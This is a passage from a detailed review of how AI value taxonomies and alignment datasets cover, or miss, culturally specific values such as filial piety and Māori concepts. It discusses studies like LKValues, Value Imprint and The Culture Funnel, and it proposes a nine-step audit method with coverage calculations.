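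In one example, a university enforces court orders and calls in the police to deal with a student siege, and the explanation presents this as supporting authority. The students presumably had values too, which another example might have supported, but no example could weigh the two sides because every explanation had to end in support of a value. Muthugala and colleagues chose this rule to keep the training consistent and positive, and they list the lack of conflicts between values as a limitation. A model trained this way learns to praise each value separately, which gives it little help in deciding between values when they conflict.

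The survey included Tamil, but the training data and the test are only in English and Sinhala. The team attributes this to the limited scope of a first release and the cost of translating, rewriting and checking everything. They caution that the test doesn't fully cover Tamil-speaking Sri Lanka and plan to add Tamil later. The instructions for writing the examples also mention Buddhist ethics, and in the "Sri Lankan" version of the test, models are told to follow "Sri Lankan Sinhalese Buddhist customs". Tamil and Muslim respondents helped choose the 40 values, but they may not recognise the society in which the model learns to apply them.

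### What the fine-tuning changed

The test has 1,000 questions, each with two statements. A model must decide whether only the first is justifiable, only the second, both or neither. About half the questions come from Sri Lankan school examinations, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rest. Sri Lankan students from several ethnic groups checked all the questions.

The team trained three small models on the new examples plus 50,000 ordinary Sinhala instructions. They trained all three with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights, and also retrained all the weights of the smallest.

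| Model and method | English accuracy | Sinhala accuracy | Invalid answers in Sinhala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, all weights | 0.729 → 0.925 | 0.491 → 0.801 | 34.5% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, LoRA | 0.729 → 0.739 | 0.491 → 0.841 | 34.5% → 0.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, LoRA | 0.726 → 0.736 | 0.563 → 0.735 | 25.5% → 1.6% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, LoRA | 0.813 → 0.730 | 0.655 → 0.408 | 0% → 0% |

The Qwen models' large gains in Sinhala came partly from following the format more often. Before training, the 4B model gave no valid answer about a third of the time, and these cases counted as errors. Among its valid answers, accuracy was already 0.75, and it rose to 0.80 or 0.84 depending on the method. The 9B model's accuracy on valid answers was 0.76 before training and 0.75 after, so its judgment didn't improve.

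The English scores hide another problem. Macro-F1 is a measure that averages performance over the four possible answers, so a model can't do well on it by always giving the same one. If A is correct for a share $p$ of the questions, a model that always answers A has an accuracy of $p$ and a macro-F1 of

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

With $p = 0.74$, this is 0.213. The 9B model's English results matched these values both before and after training, with accuracy of about 0.74 and macro-F1 of about 0.21, so it was apparently answering A nearly every time. The 4B model trained with LoRA did much the same in English. Only retraining all the weights of the 4B model clearly improved the results, giving a macro-F1 of at least 0.84.

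Aya got worse, mainly because it began to reject both statements far too often. But annotators' average rating of its written explanations in English rose from 5.3 to 8.8 out of 10. Muthugala and colleagues suggest that Aya learned to explain values without learning to judge between statements, which fits the training examples, since they contained explanations but no choices. They also suggest that it may need different training settings.

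It is hard to tell how much of any improvement depended on the values being Sri Lankan. The general Sinhala instructions could account for some of it, and the researchers compared each trained model with its untrained version, not with one trained on a generic list of values. Gemma 4 31B, which had none of this training, scored 0.953 overall, and telling it to answer as a Sri Lankan changed its score by less than two points. In one question, a colleague is spreading false rumours about you, and the correct answer is to talk to the colleague calmly instead of spreading rumours in return. People in most countries would probably agree. The team describes the test as measuring how well models apply widely shared values in Sri Lankan settings, so a high score is weak evidence that a model understands values that other societies don't share.

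### Familiar names with other meanings

A match between two entries can also mislead when both lists use the same word. For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 AI experts from 10 countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh, Jamaica and New Zealand. They asked each one to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy "based on your cultural context".

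Many AI ethics guidelines treat privacy as an individual's control over personal data. In the interviews, people often described it as belonging to a family or community, which decides together what to share. For example, a woman who wants to upload her DNA to a genealogy website could decide alone under the individual meaning, but the collective meaning gives her relatives a say because the data also reveals things about them. A taxonomy with an entry for privacy would appear to cover both meanings, but a model trained on the individual one would give advice that people who see privacy as collective consider wrong. Huang and colleagues describe one of their top-level groups as covering the ethical treatment of "individuals and information", which fits the individual meaning better.

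The meaning of transparency changed in a similar way. One expert described farmers who asked how an AI tool predicted rain and became uncomfortable about sharing their data when nobody could explain it. They needed a reason to trust the tool, which a technical description of the model might not have given them. Fairness was mainly about who can use a system and who has a say in it, whereas technical work often defines it as equal results for different groups. The experts also raised respect, community and collective well-being, which they thought the usual guidelines neglect.

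These interviews show that the other meanings exist but not how common they are. The team contacted experts for depth and doesn't present them as representative. No country had more than three participants. Asking people about their cultural context also encourages them to describe differences. Some of the meanings are hard to trace to a culture. For example, the paper attributes a remark about what "we" say in Māori culture to a participant listed under Bangladesh, which is probably a labelling error.

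Translating a local term into English can create the same confusion. Two recent documents use several of the same Māori values. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (2026) applies them to handling research data, and *CCBENCH* (2026) uses them as labels in a test of how models answer health questions.

| Māori value | English gloss for research data | English gloss in the health test |
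|---|---|---|
| *Rangatiratanga* | authority | autonomy and self-determination |
| *Kotahitanga* | collective benefits | collectivism and unity |
| *Whanaungatanga* | obligations | connection and relationship |
| *Manaakitanga* | reciprocity | hospitality and care |

A program that matched values by their English glosses could easily place *rangatiratanga* under authority in moral foundations theory. That foundation concerns deference, but in the research document the word means that Māori people hold authority over their own data, which is nearly the opposite. The second gloss would suggest Schwartz's self-direction, which also fits poorly because it is about individual independence, while the health test applies the label to a patient who waits to consult the family before deciding.

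The research document also includes *whakapapa*, which in this context means the genealogical ties that link data to people and places, and *kaitiakitanga*, the duty to care for data for future generations. Neither has an obvious equivalent among Schwartz's nineteen values. But the document presents them as principles for managing data, so we can't tell from it how much weight Māori people give them elsewhere in life.

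One response is to allow looser matches. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) compares 12 Chinese social values with Schwartz's circle and matches some of them to a whole region of the circle. This avoids the false precision of forcing each value into one category, but it makes a gap harder to see, because almost any value will fit in a large enough region.

### How local a local list is

Many projects that aim to represent a particular society are only partly local. For *CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024), native or near-native speakers selected 699 statements from official bodies, civil rights groups and news agencies in eight countries, including Turkey and Singapore. A much narrower group of five coauthors, all White and based in the US, the UK or the EU, then decided which values the statements expressed.

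*NileChat* (2025) presents a model for Egyptian and Moroccan users. Its developers measured local values with the World Values Survey, a questionnaire from outside both countries, and produced training text by having another model play local characters. On the Moroccan questions, the trained model did better than the model it started from on everything except religious values and an index of postmaterialism. But the survey can't reveal a Moroccan value that its questions don't cover. Treating a whole region as one culture leaves out more values, and *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025) criticises developers for doing this when they present models as aligned with "Arabic culture".

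Finding enough people to check the work is hard. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a set of safety policies and dialogues in African languages, started from questions written by people but relied heavily on models to expand them. It had one expert validator for a subset of four languages and none for another seven.

Larger and more varied samples are possible. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tests models against the Arab Opinion Index, which is based on face-to-face interviews with 33,300 people in 14 countries, about 160 times as many as LKValues surveyed. The paper takes no position on whether models should match the survey. For *SAFARI* (2026), interviewers telephoned people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa and spoke to them in their own languages. They collected stereotypes, not values, but the same method could reach people who would never fill in an online form, including the elderly parents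 who are the subject of many questions about filial piety.

### Values chosen in particular situations

The Sri Lankan respondents judged values that researchers had chosen, while participants in the four-country study by Yao and colleagues had more freedom. The team recruited at least 150 people in each of China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, checked their ties to the community, and looked for variety in age, gender, region and ethnicity. The resulting dataset, Re³Culture, keeps each person's answers separate, so a minority's values can remain in it without majority support.

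Participants chose a topic, such as family or work, and wrote three to five principles about how people should behave. Together they wrote more than 20,000 principles. They also picked questions they considered realistic, important and distinctive to their culture. For each question, they ranked the relevant values from a prepared list, added any that were missing, and wrote an answer. The principles are probably the best place to look for values that existing frameworks lack, because people wrote them without choosing from a list.

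GPT-5.2 filtered the prepared questions before participants saw them. In the last step, it kept only questions that involved a value dimension from Schwartz, Hofstede or two other established frameworks, to exclude those on which cultures differ only superficially. But this would also have removed any question whose only important value lies outside all four frameworks, leaving participants little chance to add that value.

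Yao and colleagues also tested how well a person's answers to Schwartz's questionnaire predict which of two values that person puts first in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors may come from the model that translated people's chosen values into Schwartz's terms. Still, the result is a reason not to treat endorsement of a value as a measure of its weight. For example, 97% of Sri Lankan respondents endorse respect for elders, but we can't infer from this how often they would put it before their own careers.

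Differences within each society were also large. On Schwartz's questionnaire, the average difference between demographic groups in the same culture was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures. One or two interviews per country, as in most of Oguine and colleagues' sample, therefore can't show whether a meaning is national or personal.

When Yao and colleagues had models simulate members of the four communities, the simulated answers varied less than real people's and were closest to those of adults aged 18 to 44. In Singapore, the simulated answers matched Chinese, Malay and Indian participants better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. They were also generally closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what they personally valued. Chatbots that search the internet for a country's values may well have the same bias, in which case the 15 candidates that chatbots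 contributed to LKValues would mostly be values that Sri Lankans are publicly known for.

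## What audits of preference and training data find

The Sri Lankan team trained models on a value list and published each step. No work covered here shows a commercial developer training a released model on a machine-generated value taxonomy. Developers train models on written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, and researchers have used a machine-generated taxonomy to test those principles.

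### Testing a model's written principles

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for contradictions and gaps in model specifications like OpenAI's. They drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues had extracted from conversations with Claude. For each pair, they had three models write a user request that made it hard to serve both values. In one request, written for "task adherence" and "business optimization", the user asks for a paragraph without caveats promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

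The team then had the models rewrite each request to favour one value or the other, which tripled the number of requests. Removing refusals and incomplete attempts left more than 410,000, of which about 300,000 differed enough from one another to be useful.

Random pairing ignores how common a value is in the original conversations. Each value on the list should appear in about

$$\frac{2 \times 150{,}000}{3{,}307} \approx 91$$

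pairs, so filial piety probably got about as many scenarios as helpfulness did. For this use, a value's weight hardly matters, but whether it is on the list matters a great deal.

Twelve models answered the requests. For each value in a pair, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly opposing the value) to 6 (strongly favouring it) and then placed the models' answers on it. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. The team also had three models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. The judges found fault with all five answers for 1.1% of requests in a random sample, and for 5.1% of requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly.

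Disagreement therefore seems useful for finding requests that a specification handles badly, although any two judges gave the same verdict only about 70% of the time. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change because they conflicted with the family's beliefs. OpenAI's o3 judged that an answer supplying this curriculum complied with the specification, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that it did not.

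Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers use the method to improve their specifications. If a developer then trained a model on the revised specification, gaps in the taxonomy could affect the model even though it was never trained on the taxonomy. For example, if no scenario raised a conflict over *izzat*, nobody would see how the specification handles one. The team also grouped the values in the models' answers into only 26 broad categories, so filial piety can be used to generate scenarios but has no separate result.

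### A hierarchy built on human theories

In VALUEFLOW, Kim and colleagues build a hierarchy of values from theories about people, combining Schwartz's values, moral foundations theory, and philosophers' lists of duties and rights. They use the hierarchy to steer a model towards chosen values and to score how strongly its answers express them. They also train a small model to place texts in the hierarchy, but they use it only to measure values, not to answer users.

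A panel of seven language models sorts each text into the hierarchy, one level at a time. A category wins if at least five models choose it or if it leads by two votes. Otherwise the panel votes again with "neutral" as an option, and a text that a majority labels neutral is not sorted any further. A text about a value outside all four theories could easily be labeled neutral or put in the closest category, even if it fits poorly.

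The team also added 142 values, 158 duties and 107 rights in plain language to make the hierarchy easier to use. Kaleido, the model trained on GPT-4's lists, generated the candidates, and people then reviewed them.

The team's comparison of scoring methods gives reason for caution about training on such scores, as Ye and colleagues did. When several models rated how strongly a text supported or opposed a value, their ratings had opposite signs for 48% of texts. Asking models to rank texts against one another reduced this to 29%, which is still high.

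### Seven values in three public datasets

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) audited three public datasets: Anthropic's collection of preferred and rejected answers, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, and Alpaca GPT-4, a set of instructions with answers by GPT-4.

The researchers built their taxonomy by hand. In October 2023 they searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for the phrase "human value". After removing duplicates they had 2,326 articles, and they kept 120. They rejected 1,623 of the others for not discussing values in a way that seemed relevant to AI. That criterion favours values that people who write about AI ethics already discuss. They assigned one value to each remaining article and grouped the values into seven categories. They acknowledge that their focus was "primarily on Western values".

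Five American, Indian, Nigerian and Pakistani researchers then assigned one category to each of 6,501 conversations from Anthropic's dataset. They agreed closely on a trial set of 200. The team used these labels to train RoBERTa, a small language model suited to classification, and ran it on all three datasets.

| Category | Labelled by hand (Anthropic sample) | Anthropic, preferred answers | Anthropic, rejected answers | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
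|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 36.96% | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

The other four categories are duty and accountability, civility and tolerance, empathy and helpfulness, and well-being and peace. Each made up between 6% and 10% of the hand-labelled sample. Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets mostly contain values about information and few prosocial or democratic ones. They worry that a model trained on these datasets will handle the rarer values badly.

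The classifier was right about 80% of the time, and 84% of the time in a separate check of 500 results. That is accurate enough to support the broad pattern, although the classifier did noticeably worse on empathy and well-being. It is less clear what the labels measure. A question about which branch of the military has the most personnel counts as wisdom and knowledge. An exchange in which a user asks how to buy a slave and gets the reply "Are you sure you want to do that?" counts as justice. The low figure for justice therefore means that few users raised such subjects, and doesn't measure how fair the answers were.

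The figures for preferred and rejected answers are almost identical, which supports this reading, because some difference should appear if the labels captured what raters rewarded. In Anthropic's dataset, the two versions of a conversation are the same until the last answer, and the classifier reads at most 128 tokens, or about a hundred words. In a longer conversation, it would never reach the answer that the rater's choice depended on. For WebGPT, the team classified the first of the two answers, regardless of which one the rater preferred, and Alpaca GPT-4 has only one answer per instruction.

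Researchers have to compare the two answers in each pair to find out which values raters reward, as Liu and colleagues did when they labelled preference data with values from Anthropic's constitution. The audit by Obi and colleagues is better evidence about the data's subject matter than about which values raters reward. It also can't show whether filial piety is rare in these datasets, because no category clearly includes it, and even "duty and accountability" covers only obligations to society and at work.

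### How much cultural content survives after pretraining

Data used later in training might contain less material that could teach a model a society's values. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) checked for this by using Cohere's Command A model to tag 5.6 million texts from ten datasets. They counted a text as cultural if it involved cultural knowledge, social norms, preferences or bias, or just mentioned things like food and holidays.

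| Stage of training | Dataset | Share tagged as cultural |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 64.99% |
| Instruction tuning | Dolci Instruct | 12.06% |
| Alignment | UltraFeedback | 17.89% |
| Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.76% |

The paper describes a consistent decline in the share of cultural data at each stage, but the overall share is higher for alignment than for instruction tuning. The alignment share is lower in seven of the paper's eleven subjects, including law and the humanities. It is higher overall because 42% of the instruction data is mathematics, compared with 4% of the alignment data. If the instruction data had the same mix of subjects as the alignment data, about 20% of it would be cultural, which is close to the alignment share.

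The same kind of calculation helps to explain the much larger fall after pretraining. If instruction data kept its own mix of subjects but was as cultural within each subject as the pretraining data, its cultural share would be about 35%. The change of subjects would then account for 30 of the 53 percentage points lost. Combining pretraining's mix of subjects with the instruction data's lower rates instead attributes only 14 points to the change of subjects. Either way, at least 23 points were lost within subjects.

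That part could come largely from how the team tagged the data. They tagged whole pretraining documents, but only the prompts, not the answers, in later data. A long document is much more likely to mention a country or a custom than a one-line request. The team justifies tagging only prompts by assuming that if a prompt has cultural content, any adequate answer will too. They describe the result as an optimistic estimate of what a model could learn.

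That assumption leaves out the answer, which matters most for values. A user might write, "I've been offered a job in another city, but my mother is seventy-eight. What should I do?" The tagger could reasonably find nothing cultural in this. An answer that treats living with one's mother as a duty would teach a model something very different from one that recommends a good care home, but both examples would get the same tags.

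The sampling makes the first figure hard to interpret as well. The team took 100,000 English documents from CulturaX and 10,000 from each of the other languages, so small languages make up a much larger share of the sample than of the full collection. Many of the texts counted as cultural also have little to do with values. For example, 95% of translation requests across the main training datasets and a collection of real chatbot conversations counted as cultural.

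Human annotators disagree about these tags too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement on the culture tag ranged from 0.24 for French to 0.57 for Korean. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trouble sorting topics from web pages into 14 cultural categories. Agreement between its two annotators was 0.25, and the automatic labels matched the annotators' agreed answer only 22% of the time.

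Al Ghussin and colleagues also found that a sample can show gaps that the full data doesn't have. In an early version of their audit, which used a small sample of the English pages, the Caribbean seemed to lack enough text in every cultural category. Those gaps disappeared in the full set of 30.9 billion documents, where every combination of category and world region had at least 50 documents, although some regions had over a hundred times as many as others. The labels are unreliable, so this is only rough evidence, but it suggests that pretraining data contains at least some material from every region.

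The funnel probably exists, since mathematics and code make up much of the later data, but its size is uncertain, and it concerns cultural content in general. The choice of sources seems to matter more than the stage of training. In the Aya dataset, also made for instruction tuning, 68% of the prompts are cultural, probably because people from many language communities wrote them.

Adding more cultural examples may not be enough. Sahu and colleagues trained a small model further on only the cultural part of its instruction data, which raised its score on a test of social norms by just 0.2 points and lowered its mathematics score by 5. They also trained a copy from an earlier stage on all the data, with the tags written into the examples. It scored 8 points higher on social norms than a copy trained the same way without tags, and 1 point lower on everyday cultural knowledge. Tags can apparently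 help a model use what is already in the data, although they can't fill gaps in it.

### Naming the reasons behind a preference

Raters usually record only which answer they preferred, so researchers have to infer why. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, have a language model generate a preference taxonomy, or list of possible reasons, in five steps:

1. A program picks pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
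2. The model writes reasons for choosing each option.
3. It groups the reasons and condenses them into ten or fifteen dimensions, each with a name and a description of its two ends.
4. It compares many pairs of options on each dimension, and a program turns these comparisons into scores.
5. The program finds the direction in the options' embeddings that best predicts the scores for each dimension.

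For chatbot answers, the fifteen dimensions include conciseness, structure, clarity, emotional resonance, practicality and formality. Most describe an answer's manner. The closest to social values are "community focus" and "authenticity", whose model-generated description includes cultural nuance. None refers to family or religion. Together, the fifteen account for 6.2% of the variation between answers, while the best possible set of fifteen would account for about 43%. This gap doesn't mean that most of people's reasons for preferring an answer are missing, because answers can vary in ways people don't care about.

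Tests with people suggest that the method works reasonably well on other material. In an experiment with 450 people and moral dilemmas from DailyDilemmas, ten dimensions predicted participants' choices 8.1 percentage points better than ten random directions did. A similar experiment with films let participants confirm or remove the reasons that the program inferred for their choices. They preferred the resulting description of their tastes, but its predictions didn't improve. Participants' approval of a preference taxonomy is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate.

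Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't compare their dimensions with an outside list of values. A language model supplied the reasons, so the dimensions also can't show which reasons a particular group of raters has. Other methods start from real choices. Inverse Constitutional AI (Findeis and colleagues, 2024) takes preference data and produces a short list of written principles that could explain it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues (2025) look for features of answers that people have already judged and then describe those features in words.

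Starting from people's choices has its own problem if most of the people are alike. Models of preference commonly assume that the probability of somebody choosing answer $a$ over answer $b$ is

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_k \theta_k (a_k - b_k)}}$$

where $a_k$ is how much of quality $k$ answer $a$ has, and $\theta_k$ is how much that quality matters to the raters. If a rater chooses the answer with one more unit of a quality a share $p$ of the time, other things being equal, then $\theta_k = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

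Suppose 95 of 100 raters don't care whether an answer considers the user's parents, and choose answers that do half the time. The other five choose them 90% of the time. Together, the 100 raters choose them 52% of the time.

| Raters | How often they choose the answer that considers the parents | Weight $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| The 95 who don't mind | 50% | 0 |
| The five who do | 90% | 2.20 |
| All 100 together | 52% | 0.08 |

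The pooled weight is about one twenty-seventh of the weight for the five raters. If all 100 raters preferred the shorter answer 65% of the time, brevity would have a weight of 0.62, and a method that kept only the strongest dimensions would keep brevity and drop consideration for parents. Strong preferences can also cancel out. If half the raters choose religious answers 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, the pooled weight is zero.

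Preference data can miss a quality even if every rater cares about it. When both answers in each pair have the same amount of that quality, $a_k - b_k$ is zero and the raters' choices can't show whether they prefer more of it. The Community Alignment study found that models' ordinary answers seldom express traditional values, so preference data could well miss those values in this way.

Wojtowicz and colleagues give each person separate weights, which prevents a majority from overriding a minority on a listed dimension. But their method ignores differences between options that fall outside the shared list of dimensions, so a person can't give weight to a reason that isn't on the list. Fitting a separate list for each of several groups of raters and comparing the results would show how much this matters in practice, but they did not try this.

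### When training on one value moves others

If training on some values also changes others, a value could shift without appearing in any training example. Chen and Shen (2026) measured such side effects among Schwartz's ten values in *Value Alignment Tax*. They had a model write 264 everyday scenes set in 12 countries, such as a free health fair at a crowded community centre. For each scene, the model wrote one action that expressed and one that suppressed each of the 56 items in Schwartz's original questionnaire, such as honouring parents and elders. This produced 29,568 actions. Models rated held-out actions on a five-point scale before and after an intervention meant to strengthen or weaken one value.

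Most of the experiments changed only the prompt, by adding examples of decisions that favoured or opposed the target value. In one, discouraging power apparently discouraged helping as well. In the health fair scenario, the model's original response was to guide families to services and offer to watch their children, but after the change it waited quietly and let them manage alone.

To measure such effects overall, Chen and Shen calculated how much each value shifted in each sample, and then the correlation $R_{uw}$ between the shifts in every two values $u$ and $w$. Their score for the whole system is

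$$\text{tax} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{u \neq w} R_{uw}^2}$$

The paper's formula doesn't explicitly exclude each value's correlation with itself, but the published scores are possible only if those correlations are excluded. That leaves 90 terms in the sum, so the score is three times the typical correlation. Scores in the main prompting experiments were always between 0.09 and 0.15, which means the typical correlation was only 0.03 to 0.05. Some of this could be chance, because the paper gives no figure for values that move independently. Conformity, tradition and security were often among the values that moved most with others, and filial piety is closely related to the first two. But the evidence that training one value broadly reorganises the others is weak.

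The team fine-tuned only one model, Qwen3-4B. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives the average gain on the target value, and the team treats a higher gain as better.

| Target | Aim | Gain with supervised fine-tuning | Gain with DPO |
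|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | weaken | 0.253 | 0.081 |
| Hedonism | weaken | 0.069 | 0.091 |
| Power | weaken | −0.011 | 0.093 |
| Security | strengthen | −0.118 | −0.148 |

Training meant to strengthen security apparently weakened it with both methods, so even the intended effects were unreliable. The paper says supervised fine-tuning produced larger gains with modest drawbacks, but its example is power, where the gain was close to zero or negative at every stage of training.

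Chen and Shen also trained only on values from Schwartz's list and measured effects only on that list. None of the training experiments covered here, including theirs, tested what happens to a value that is left out.

A direct test would train two copies of a model on equally large datasets that differ only in whether they include examples of filial piety. Researchers could then give both copies scenarios in which duty to an ageing parent conflicts with a career, a marriage or the parent's own wishes. The copy trained without the examples would almost certainly still know what filial piety is from pretraining, but it might give the duty less weight. Sahu and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how much of the cultural knowledge from pretraining is lost in later training. If the two copies gave much the same advice, a gap in a training list would be less serious than it looks. If the copy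 trained without the examples consistently favoured the career, developers could change a model's advice to families by overlooking a value.

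## How to audit a taxonomy before it shapes training data

Gaps in a value list take the least work to fix before anyone writes training examples from it. The audit has nine steps, and a few people with a budget for interviews could do most of the work. Researchers have tried some of the steps separately, and some come from other fields, but nobody seems to have applied the whole sequence to a value taxonomy.

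| Step | What the team does | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States the population and the use | Yes, in projects such as LKValues |
| 2 | Builds a reference list from human frameworks and local lists, without a model | In part; most local projects let a model help |
| 3 | Has two native speakers match entries | Proposal; researchers have matched lists themselves or with a program |
| 4 | Computes coverage, overall and for each group | Overall, yes; for each group, a proposal |
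| 5 | Estimates what is still unseen | Standard in linguistics and ecology; a proposal for values |
| 6 | Compares weights | Yes |
| 7 | Lets group members judge the definitions | Proposal, apart from small checks of whole lists |
| 8 | Trains small models with and without the added values | Proposal; related experiments exist |
| 9 | Publishes deletions and dissent | In part |

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to train a chatbot to give advice about family and work. The chatbot's users will live in a country with a large community, group A, and a small one, group B. A language model has written the value taxonomy, and the company wants to know whose values are missing from it.

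### Choosing a population and asking it

The team first writes down whose values the list should cover and what the list is for, because both determine what counts as a gap. Leaving out filial piety is a gap if the chatbot advises families, but not if it only fills in tax forms. Naming a country isn't specific enough. *Do LLMs Have Values?* sorts World Values Survey respondents into five types by their Schwartz values and finds that countries are mixtures of these types in different proportions. The team should therefore decide, before it sees any results, which communities, languages and age groups it will report on separately.

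The reference list can start from Schwartz's nineteen values, the moral foundations, the 40 items of the Chinese Value Survey and any lists from the society itself, including values that an earlier survey rejected. Combining several theories doesn't guarantee breadth. *VALCON* (2026) draws its 158 principles from Maslow, Schwartz and the German philosopher Max Scheler, all from the Western academic tradition. Its developers tested the principles in Chinese and English for China, the United States and Portugal, but caution that the results don't show that the principles are universal across cultures. Value Imprint's hand-made categories had a similar Western focus.

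The team therefore also needs to interview people, in their own language and with an open question about what matters to them. If a share $p$ of a group would mention a value, the number of interviews that gives a 95% chance of hearing it at least once is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

That means 14 interviews for a value that 20% of the group would mention, and 59 for one that 5% would mention. These numbers apply to each group, so 59 interviews spread across the whole country would include only a few people from group B.

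An interviewer who keeps asking "what else?" also gets much more from the same number of people. Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018), in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, analysed 28 sets of interviews in which 1,147 people listed everything they could think of on a topic, such as fruits or things that mothers do. Ten people's full lists contained 95% of the most salient items, meaning those that at least a fifth of people named. When the researchers kept only three answers per person, the figure fell to 53%.

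Language models should not suggest or tidy up entries at this stage. They may well miss the same values as the model that wrote the taxonomy, since a model can't list a value it has no name for.

### Matching entries by hand

Two native speakers of the group's language then work separately through the reference list and look for each value in the taxonomy. They read the full definitions, not just the labels, and record whether the closest entry is the same, broader or narrower, or "none" if nothing comes close. For filial piety, an entry about the respect and care that children owe their parents counts as the same, "family bonds" is broader, and "visiting one's parents" is narrower.

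A model could do this faster. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested how well models recognise values. They collected 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values, and asked models to name the three values each text expressed most clearly. They excluded one of 21 model runs because it produced too many unusable answers. In the other 20, the first choice was right 68% of the time, and the right value was among the three choices 89% of the time.

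Models recognised only 47.5% of the texts about universalism and 60.5% of those about tradition. They labelled 13.7% of the tradition texts as conformity but only 2.3% of the conformity texts as tradition. The researchers read the cases that most models got wrong and found that the models had reduced inherited practices to obedience. A model that made the same mistake when matching value lists could record a family ritual as obedience, and the audit would miss a gap in tradition.

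The 68% is hard to compare with human performance. The correct answers came from two other models, and the researchers kept only texts on which those two agreed, which probably made the test easier for models. But the models received no definitions of the values, while the twelve human annotators did. The two people who read each text chose the same value only 62.4% of the time. The test also involved classifying texts, not matching one list to another. Even so, the result is a good reason to have people check a model's matches, especially for tradition. A model could save time by suggesting three candidates for each value, provided the coders search the whole taxonomy when none fits.

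Programs that compare wording have a different weakness in that they can count a broad value and a narrower one as the same. In *Agent-as-Peer-Debriefer*, Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the themes that models found in interviews to those that human researchers found. Their program counted two themes as the same if their similarity was at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. It had converted the scores from a scale of −1 to 1, on which the cutoff was only 0.4. The team inspected pairs near the cutoff and found it reasonable for their purpose. In a value audit, "filial piety" and "family bonds" could easily pass such a test, and the program wouldn't record that the second is broader.

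The coders will sometimes disagree, as the Russian annotators did. The team can discuss these cases but should keep both original judgments and calculate coverage twice, once counting only matches both coders accepted and once counting matches either accepted. Russo and colleagues published only a single agreed list.

### Coverage, overall and for each group

Let $R_g$ be the set of values on the reference list that group $g$ mentioned. The taxonomy's coverage of that group is

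$$C_g = \frac{\text{number of values in } R_g \text{ with a match}}{\text{number of values in } R_g}$$

Lin and colleagues call the same formula "recall". They also report the reverse, the share of machine-made themes that match a human one, but recall is the measure that reveals gaps. The two can be very different. On one set of interviews, GPT-5 working alone found 70.6% of the human themes, but only 23.6% of its own themes matched a human one.

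In the invented example, group A mentioned 100 values and group B mentioned 40. Both groups mentioned 12 of these, so the reference list has 128 values.

| | Same | Broader | Narrower | None | Coverage (same only) | Coverage (same or broader) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 12 | 3 | 5 | 80% | 92% |
| Group B | 16 | 14 | 2 | 8 | 40% | 75% |
| Whole list | 87 | 23 | 5 | 13 | 68% | 86% |

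A company that accepted broader matches and looked only at the whole list would report 86%. Under the stricter rule, the taxonomy covers only two in five of the values group B mentioned. The stricter figure matters more if the company plans to write training examples for each entry, because examples about "family bonds" may never mention what children owe their parents. Both percentages also depend on how finely the reference list divides values, so the team should publish that list with the results.

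### Testing the list on texts that nobody has used

Interviews are slow, but a program can supplement them by testing the taxonomy on new text. In *Agentic Clustering*, Löwe and Silcock (2026) built a system in which several model agents draft lists of categories from samples of a text collection and merge them. An auditor agent then tries to assign texts that no agent has seen to these categories. For each text, it either answers "none" or picks a category and rates its confidence from 1 to 5. The system normally stops when more than 85% of the new texts fit, average confidence in every category is at least 4, and a critic agent finds no serious fault. It also stops if the last few changes brought no improvement.

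The system produced better categories than earlier methods on most of seven public datasets, all in English and none about values. Removing all the checking after the first draft lowered the main score by only 0.01 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. But when the agents that wrote the drafts saw half as much text, the checking corrected seven times as much error in the number of categories. Checking seems to help most when the first draft is poor, and a model's first draft of a value list for a less familiar society may well be poor.

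An overall threshold of 85% is risky for a value audit. If group B supplies 5% of the texts and none fit the taxonomy, while 90% of group A's do, overall coverage is $0.95 \times 0.90 = 85.5\%$ and the taxonomy passes. The team should apply the threshold to each group separately. The auditor also draws its texts from the same collection as the other agents, so it can't find a value missing from the whole collection. Because the auditor is a model, it may also force an unfamiliar value into a familiar category. Löwe and Silcock warn that the models' biases, including how they handle non-Western contexts, carry over into the categories.

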